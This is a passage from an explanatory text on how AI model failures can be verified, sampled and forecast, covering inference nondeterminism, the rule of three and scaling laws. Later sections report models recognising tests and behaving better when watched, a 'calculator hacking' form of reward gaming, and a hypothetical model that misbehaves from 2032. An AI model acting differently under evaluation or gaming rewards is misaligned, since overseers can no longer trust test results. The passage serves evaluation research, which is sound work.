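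This worst-case result implies that no known method is fast for every ReLU network and every rule, but a typical network could still be easy to check. In the tiny example, one of the four combinations was impossible, and in a larger network a verifier may be able to rule out enormous numbers of combinations at once. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, puts off splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as it can. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that Reluplex may still need exponential time in the worst case. On the ACAS Xu networks, though, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

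Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a certain situation with an intruder directly ahead. The 42 proofs took less than eight hours in total. A rule about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours, and Reluplex proved it for 41 networks but ran out of time on the other four. For another rule, it found an input on which a network gave the wrong advice. This fault had also appeared in simulations, and the developers could correct it by retraining. These figures are from 2017 and don't indicate what the best verifiers can do now, but they show that NP-completeness does not make useful proofs impossible.

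Language models are harder to verify. Even GPT-1 has 36,864 neurons for each token of the prompt. Its attention steps also multiply activations by one another, so fixing the state of every neuron would not leave a linear formula. A verifier also needs the rule in mathematical form. "Clear of conflict never has the best score" can be written as a comparison between numbers, but nobody knows how to do the same for "this advice about two drugs is dangerous". The lack of a precise rule is probably the most serious obstacle, because a faster verifier would not provide one.

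The hardness result concerns whether a bad input exists at all. It does not rule out good estimates of how common bad inputs are.

### Small changes to the input

Proofs and tests would both be easier if similar inputs always led to similar outputs, since one test could then cover many inputs. Katz and colleagues checked whether this held for one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs. For three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in the network's input values could alter the advice. For the other two, no change of up to 0.025 altered the advice, but some change of up to 0.05 did. The researchers had to check each input separately to learn how stable the network was around it.

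For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a change of wording. "Can I take these together?" and "Is it safe to take both of these?" mean much the same to a pharmacist, but they consist of different tokens, so the network's calculations differ from the first step. Training encourages the model to answer both in the same way, and it often does, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. GPT-3's failures on the altered false-belief puzzles show how badly a model can perform when the wording changes.

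Even rounding errors can change a model's answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models the same prompts on different hardware set-ups, always taking the most probable token. At one point in a reply, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, which differed only by rounding errors, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the reply continued with a different word.

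Such errors can also reach the final answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that varying only the server's load, with identical prompts, changed the answers to 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K (2.5%). A change of wording disturbs the calculation far more than rounding does, so rewording the questions would probably change at least as many answers. The size of that effect will depend on the model and the kind of question, so testers have to measure it in each case.

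### How one different token changes the rest

A single different token changes the input to every later step. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 chat requests one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and recorded 512 tokens of each reply. They then sent the same requests to a busy server. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical, and some replies matched throughout. But after the first different token, most replies differed again almost immediately.

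Longer replies give more opportunities for a first difference. If each token independently had a probability p of differing, the chance that n tokens would all match would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, this is about 60% for 512 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000 tokens. These figures are only an illustration, because real differences occur mainly where two candidates are almost tied. But they help explain why the problem is worst for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer.

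Yuan and colleagues tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and number of requests processed together. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model's text diverged between combinations for more than 90% of the problems. The standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one percentage point, because different chains of working can reach the same answer and some errors cancel out. The standard deviation was about nine points on AIME'24, a harder test with only 30 problems, where each answer moves the score by 3.3 points.

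### Why temperature zero can give different text

The same prompt often gives different text even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, with no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. According to a summary with the same title on OpenAI's forum, in the main experiment they ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and got 80 different completions.

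The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, a commentary on the post, gives an example in a 16-bit format that can store only whole numbers in the range around 1,250:

(1230 + 23.4) + 23.4 = 1276

1230 + (23.4 + 23.4) = 1277

In the first line, the computer rounds 1253.4 down to 1253 before it adds the last number, then rounds down again. In the second, it adds the small numbers first, so it loses less to rounding.

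The order varies mainly because the batch size does, according to He and colleagues. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the small programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, divide up long sums differently depending on the batch size. With few requests, for example, a kernel may split one sum among several processors to keep them all busy. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which a customer can't see. Many people had assumed that the order varied because the parallel processors on a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times, but He and colleagues found that this was not the main cause, since most operations in a forward pass give exactly the same result when repeated on the same data. They add in their post that the problem also affects servers with other kinds of chip, according to Willison (2025),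 in *11th September 2025*.

The fix is to make the kernels batch-invariant, so that they add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. He and colleagues rewrote the three kinds of operation that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, attention and a rescaling step called normalisation. In attention, for instance, they fixed the size of each piece of the sum instead of the number of pieces. All 1,000 runs then gave the same completion. In one speed test, the new kernels took 42 seconds for a task that had taken 26.

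SGLang, another serving program, soon added a deterministic mode based on the same idea, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Gond and colleagues found that this mode could slow the whole server. When one of eleven simultaneous requests needed deterministic output, total speed fell from 931 tokens a second to 415, because the slower kernels handled the whole batch. They instead propose generating text at full speed, recomputing it in fixed-size blocks, and going back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

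Xin and colleagues reduced the slowdown by keeping the fast kernels but preventing the server from choosing between them based on the batch. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different kinds of graphics chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a system meant to remove this variation by restricting arithmetic to operations that every chip rounds identically. Another remedy is to keep more digits. When Yuan and colleagues switched from a 16-bit to a 32-bit format, the share of MATH500 problems with diverging text fell from over 90% to 2.2%, but full 32-bit calculation roughly doubles memory use and running time.

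### What stays unpredictable in a deterministic model

Engineers can therefore remove this kind of randomness if they are willing to pay for it. In a slightly simplified version of Xin and colleagues' notation, the output y is

y = F(x, s, M, D, B)

where x is the prompt, s the seed that fixes any random draws, M the model, D the hardware and software, and B the rest of the batch. Batch invariance means that changing B makes no difference. With s, M and D fixed as well, the output depends only on the prompt, even when the temperature is above zero.

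This is useful to the hospital. If a pharmacist has checked the answer to a particular prompt, the system will give the same answer tomorrow, as long as nobody changes the model or the machines. Engineers can also reproduce a bad answer and investigate it. But getting the same reply to one prompt a thousand times provides no more evidence about the reply to a different prompt than getting it once. F is still a complicated function with an enormous number of possible inputs.

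Hash functions, which computers use to check passwords and files, are an extreme case of a deterministic calculation with unpredictable outputs. They always turn the same text into the same string of characters, but changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to predict the new string without computing it. Language models are much more regular, or testing them would be pointless. That regularity comes from what they have learned, not from their being deterministic.

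### What "matrix multiplication" leaves unexplained

Being able to write F down as a sequence of matrix multiplications and a few other operations doesn't mean we understand it. Assuming that it does is the "Redescription Fallacy" again. Suppose the model correctly warns a pharmacist about one pair of drugs and wrongly approves another. It produced both answers by multiplying matrices, so that description can't explain why one was right and the other wrong. The same description also fits the network before training, when its output was nonsense.

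A printout of every number in both calculations would include the difference that led to the wrong approval, among billions of irrelevant ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains what is missing with a standard account of causation, in which one thing directly causes another if changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, would change the second or its probability. To explain the wrong approval, someone would have to find the parts of the calculation that, if changed, would turn it into a warning. Finding them would also show where to intervene, which a printout alone does not.

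### The exact simulator

A good objection is that anyone who has the weights can already predict every output by running a copy of the model beforehand. A copy with the same weights, seed, hardware and software will produce the same output as the original for the same input. If prediction means getting the output right in advance, running the copy counts, and it seems arbitrary to exclude this method because it does the whole calculation instead of taking a shortcut.

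Running a copy of the model predicts the exact wording of its reply to a known prompt, provided that engineers have removed the variation caused by batches and hardware. A hospital, for example, could run a copy first, have a pharmacist examine the output, and release it only if it is safe. This requires an extra run and adds some delay.

The copy predicts the model's answer to a given input but doesn't show whether that answer is correct. If the model is wrong, the copy gives the same wrong answer with no sign of error. Someone has to check the answer against a reliable source, such as a drug database or a pharmacist's own knowledge. Where such a source exists, running the copy and checking its answer is enough to establish whether the model is right on that input.

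The hospital can use its copy of the model to calculate the share of dangerous answers over a year only if it has a complete list of the questions. With a fixed list of 5,000, it could run every question and count the dangerous answers exactly, provided it had a way to recognise them. But pharmacists will ask questions that are not on any list, and running the copy on a selection of past questions gives only an estimate for future ones. If the model can also search the web or consult records, the results become part of its later inputs, so the copy will match it only if it receives the same results.

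The reply is weakest for behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A simulator needs an input to make a prediction, and nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which of them will cause trouble. A copy of Hilton's imagined model that misbehaves in 2032 would reproduce the bad behaviour perfectly, but only if someone thought to give it a prompt with that date.

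## Estimating how often a model fails from samples of its behaviour

To make a sampling estimate of a model's failure rate, testers run it on a random sample of prompts and count the bad answers. Suppose the hospital takes 3,000 questions at random from its pharmacists' records, and its experts judge 60 of the model's answers to be dangerous. The estimated rate is 2%, and the standard formula gives a margin of error of

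1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 3,000) ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point either way. The calculation does not depend on how the model works, or on how many other prompts someone could have typed.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the formula doesn't work when testers find no failures. A failure rate of zero in the sample gives a margin of error of zero, which would mean that 3,000 good answers prove the model never fails.

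### The rule of three

If a model fails on a proportion p of inputs, it passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

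p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications at all. A surgeon who has done 30 such operations can claim only that the risk is probably below 10%. (The exact bound is 9.5%, and the approximation improves as n grows.)

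After 3,000 tests without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a service handling a million queries a day would fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. Testers who report 3/n after every clean run will understate the true rate at most about one time in twenty. Starting from the assumption that every failure rate is equally likely gives practically the same bound. Someone with good earlier evidence that failures are rare could defend a lower bound, but would also have to defend that evidence.

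The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If the hospital writes 100 questions and rewords each of them 30 times, it has 3,000 prompts, but a model that handles one version well will probably handle most of the others. The 3,000 prompts may then provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, for which the bound is 3%. The rule also assumes that every failure is noticed. If a grader catches only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/n.

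### Software that lives depend on

A large AI company may be able to afford three million tests, but some safety requirements are too strict for any test programme to verify. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. The requirement can be as strict as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

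Butler and Finelli examined two shortcuts. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

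The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version failed on one run in a million, and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But testing cannot establish independence at this level, because it is a claim about very rare events. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Independence is also doubtful when one language model is used to check another, especially if both learned from similar data.

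The problem is less severe for a system that receives few inputs. A flight-control program handles ten or more a second, while a hospital that asks a model 100 questions a day asks only 365,000 in ten years. To limit dangerous answers to about one in that time, the hospital needs a failure rate below one in 365,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 1.1 million tests with no dangerous answers. Computers could produce that many answers fairly quickly, but Butler and Finelli note that testers must also decide whether each output is correct. If a pharmacist took one minute per answer, the checking would take about nine years of full-time work.

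Other specialists in software safety have come to similar conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Butler and Finelli's point is that testing alone cannot show that aircraft software is as reliable as its designers want, though it may well be. The claim therefore has to rest on extrapolation or on a non-experimental argument.

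### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from more detailed data than a list of passes and failures. An ordinary test runs each query once and records whether the output was bad. But chatbots sample their tokens, so one query might produce a harmful reply once in a hundred attempts and another once in a billion. Both would probably pass a single test, although the first is far more dangerous.

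Jones and colleagues call this hidden quantity a query's elicitation probability, meaning the probability that a randomly sampled reply shows the behaviour in question. Testers can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same query. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, they can instead multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's tokens. This takes a single forward pass and can reveal a chance of one in a billion without a billion attempts.

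Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. In a random set of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability will be roughly Q(1,000). If a service receives 100,000 queries, the highest will probably be near Q(100,000), which developers cannot observe directly by testing 1,000 queries.

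Their main finding is that Q(n) tends to grow in a regular way. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which is higher for more dangerous queries. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls along an approximately straight line. For the score that one query in n reaches, this means

ln(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to larger n. In terms of the original probabilities, the relation is a power law:

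−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n⁻ᵏ

with C and k constant.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst reaches 10⁻⁴. Going from the worst in 100 queries to the worst in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or one in 60. Testers can make this forecast even if none of the 1,000 test replies was harmful.

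The straight line has some support in extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to one of these types, the Gumbel. They justify this choice only by analogy with how regularly a model's loss falls during training, so support for the assumption depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

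To test their forecasting method, Jones and colleagues used another model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared these with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

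Despite the factor of 50, the average absolute error was below 0.02, because many of the probabilities were tiny. The new method was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of 50.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply if the service answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

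The chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%. Forecasts of this chance for as many as 500,000 queries, based on 1,000 test queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specified sentence, but a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a key term. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. They also tried 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a chatbot, to see whether any would make Claude choose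 multiple-choice answers such as seeking power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between two written options may not match what a model does in an open-ended task.

When failures are rare, repeated sampling takes many samples to estimate how often they happen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes importance sampling, which draws replies from a source that produces harmful ones more often, then weights each reply down by how much less likely the original model was to write it. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mix the model's token scores with those of a less safe variant, measure how often the mixtures comply with harmful requests, and extend the trend back to the original model. For Qwen 3 4B, a small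 open model, this needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The method requires a suitable variant, and the trend may not hold in other cases. Other researchers try to calculate failure probabilities from the model's weights.

Unlike the rule of three, Jones and colleagues' forecasts rely on an assumption about how elicitation probabilities are distributed. This assumption makes it possible to infer much more from the same number of queries, but the forecasts also depend heavily on ten values that would be different in another sample. The largest extrapolation the researchers could check was about a factor of a thousand. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

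### When the inputs change

The rule of three and the forecasts both assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of query is as common in one as in the other. A model's overall failure rate r is a weighted average,

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where w is the share of queries of each kind and r with a number is the failure rate on that kind. Changing the shares changes the result even if the model stays the same.

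Suppose the hospital's model passes 3,000 tests with no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. A new drug then comes on the market, and questions about it make up 1% of the total. If the model answers a fifth of these dangerously, its overall failure rate is at least 0.2%, twice the bound. The testers made no statistical mistake, but their sample contained no questions about the new drug, so it provided almost no evidence about how the model would answer them. Two models with the same score on the original 3,000 questions could follow different rules and perform very differently on the new ones.

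Users who want a harmful answer will look at what the model refused and try something else, so their later queries aren't random draws from the same distribution as their earlier ones. Jones and colleagues did not test their method under these conditions. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, which helps as long as future queries resemble past ones. If a model has a hidden failure, such as Hilton's example of a model that changes its behaviour in 2032, the elicitation probabilities of queries from earlier years may show no sign of the change, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

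Task length also affects how often a model fails. Some models now work through long sequences of actions, and short tests give little evidence about failures late in such a sequence. Even if the failure rate stayed at 0.1% per action, the chance of at least one failure in 200 actions would be about 18%. OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents and turned the observed failures into new tests. In its view, useful tests should match the mix and length of real tasks. It also found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. Tests built from observed failures are good at catching known problems, but they deliberately include difficult cases, so their failure rate is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

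### When the model recognises the test

A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test covers the right subjects in the right proportions. This recognition, whether expressed or internal, is called evaluation awareness. If it changes how the model behaves, the test results may not describe the model's behaviour in use.

A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly weaken the statistical evidence. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests and never fails a test it recognises. Only the other 300 tests then provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If it passes all of those too, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is 3/300, or 1%, instead of 0.1%. The testers would not know which 300 to count. A model might also act worse in a simulation because its actions there have no real consequences, and the tests would then overstate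 its failure rate.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange served a practical need or was meant to assess the model. The record's score was the proportion of answers that pointed to a test.

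The reported measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. In an earlier study from 2025, Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which models act on their own. The two studies used different records, so their results alone don't show how fast the ability is growing.

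Such scores depend on how researchers measure them. Li and colleagues found that every judge model rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores on real-use records. A set of questions that worked well for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08. Both effects can be larger than the differences between models.

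Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. A model that can recognise tests does not necessarily use that ability, but there is some evidence that models do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests of alignment, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

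Searching a model's text for remarks such as "this looks like a test" will miss much of its awareness of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt describing a real user and one describing an evaluator, to find a direction in the activations that separates the two situations. This direction also distinguished real chat messages from questions in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the honesty questions showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which replies did.

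This direction may represent more than "being tested". Chat messages and test questions also differ in style and subject, and the best of many layers will look better than a layer chosen in advance. A control by Heidari and colleagues using a randomly chosen direction suggests that the result is more than a general property of the activations. When they pushed the activations towards the evaluation side during writing, the model more often mentioned being tested. Pushing the other way did not reliably reduce such remarks, but there were very few to reduce.

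In many alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested and showed almost no misbehaviour. Anthropic's researchers suppressed features related to recognising tests and ran the tests again. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

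If those figures are right, the original rate of zero was at least partly a result of the model detecting the tests. The new rates may also differ from those in ordinary use, because suppressing features may affect other parts of the computation and the test scenarios are still much more provocative than most conversations. The experiment is most useful as a warning that a clean result depends on whether the model detects that it is being tested. This check requires access to the activations, so a customer such as the hospital would have to rely on the developer to run it.

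### Tests made from real conversations

Developers can also build the test from real conversations so that it resembles real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT. The researchers took conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and deceiving users about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

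After the models were released, Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the resulting rates with their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last of these, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although the method included a change made after the model's release. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

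Part of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A harder test is to compare the forecasts with a simpler method, such as OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times, and the existing tests did so 7 times.

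The new method did less well against the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed, so the assumption was hard to beat. Rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and the new method was more accurate for eight of these. Developers most need forecasts for the categories that change this much, but they cannot know in advance which ones will.

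In one forecast for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward in training that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They simulated GPT-5.4's replies in its own real conversations, compared them with what it had done in use, and traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Changes in users' conversations between releases therefore mattered less here than flaws in the simulation, though that may not hold for a product whose users or tasks change quickly.

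The simulation also produced far fewer signs of evaluation awareness than traditional tests, at rates close to those in real traffic. This is expected, since the prompts came from real users, but the model could still recognise a test without expressing it. Imitating real use is harder when a model works with tools, because a search engine or file system may no longer return what it did in the original conversation.

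OpenAI's forecasts leave out business customers, developers who use its API, and conversations with attached files. The method also simulates only one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or three in 100,000. The rule of three gives the same bound for 100,000 replies with no failures. At that rate, a service that produces a million replies a day could have 30 failures a day.

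An outside tester without OpenAI's records can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from it were weaker but still informative. The hospital has better data for its own purposes, because it can run pharmacists' past questions through a new model before adopting it. This estimate will cover only questions pharmacists have already asked, so the hospital will have to keep sampling after adoption to find out whether the questions or the answers have changed.

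## Predicting which tasks a model will get right

The hospital can't tell from an overall failure rate which questions its model will get wrong, and the rate is a poor guide to how next year's model will perform. Researchers have tried to predict both from test results, the text of the questions and the model's own words, without any knowledge of the mechanism.

### Forecasting a model before training it

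Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand how good it will be. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a network's loss, its error in predicting the next token, to the resources that go into training. A common measure of those resources is the number of arithmetic operations C, which depends on the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6ND

A model with 12 billion weights that trains on 300 billion tokens needs about 2 × 10²² operations. As C grows, the loss tends to follow a power law:

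L(C) = L∞ + a · C⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are positive constants, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large C gets, since nobody can predict every next word of real text. Suppose L∞ is 1.5, and three small training runs, each ten times larger than the last, reach losses of 2.5, 2.3 and 2.14. The part above 1.5 shrinks by a fifth each time. If that continues, a run 10,000 times larger than the smallest will reach about 1.91.

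The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted the formula to runs that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code.

Loss is an average over a lot of text, though, so a lower loss could come from better spelling or from better answers about drugs. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve some of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, using training runs with at most a thousandth of the computation. But it acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

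### The dispute over emergent abilities

Around 2022, several groups reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, were almost absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. If abilities do appear this way, researchers can't use small training runs to predict what a large model will be able to do.

Other researchers replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how people scored the tests. Suppose the answer to a sum has five tokens, and the model gets credit only if all five are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the expected score is p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so gradual improvement looks like a leap on a graph of the scores. Small tests have a similar effect. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will probably score zero on a test of 100 problems, so it will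 seem unable to solve any.

This explains many of the jumps, but the forecaster still has to predict the all-or-nothing score, because a dose with one wrong digit is no use to the hospital. A smoother measure helps only if someone can convert it into that score.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, show how the conversion fails for multiple-choice tests. Testers read off the probability that the model assigns to each option. They discard everything else the model might have written and rescale:

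share of correct option = p(correct) / Σ p(option)

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question counts as right if the correct option has the largest share of the probability the model gives to the listed options. On a question with two options, a small model might give the correct one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01. The correct option's share is 67%, so the model gets the question right. A larger model might give them 0.10 and 0.12. The correct option is five times as probable as before, but its share has fallen to 45%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

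Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely five model families' scores on each question in twelve benchmarks, or standard test sets, followed the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. After rescaling, this held for only about 40%, and for fewer still when answers were scored as simply right or wrong. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for near misses, did not restore the correlation, so a smoother measure is not always enough. The models had at most 13 billion weights, and all the tests were multiple-choice, which leaves far fewer ways to be wrong than a free-text answer about two drugs.

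A model's average performance across many tasks is easier to forecast than its performance on a single task. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, one group found in 2024 that trends became clearer when it combined dozens of benchmarks, and another found that abilities became predictable only after the loss fell below a certain threshold. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed published data and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Developers can therefore forecast a future model's loss much better than whether it will succeed at a particular task.

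Prediction is difficult partly because a test score depends on the test as well as on the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, measure ability on scales that have no upper limit. They found diminishing returns from extra weights, with only marginal gains in ability between the two largest models in the Llama family, and likewise in a family of models based on Qwen. However, they are mainly interested in predicting how an existing model will do on a single question.

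### Rating questions and models on the same scales

DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, averages 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. Used as a forecast, this average gives every problem the same chance of success, however easy or hard. Zhou and colleagues wanted a forecast that varies by question.

The study used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 kinds of demand, using written instructions with examples for each level. Eleven of these are general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A nineteenth score measures how hard the answer is to guess. A puzzle about a character's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five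 people rated a sample of the questions and reached a consensus, and GPT-4o's ratings matched it well.

Next, Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 models. For each model and each demand, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the demand level d rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − A)))

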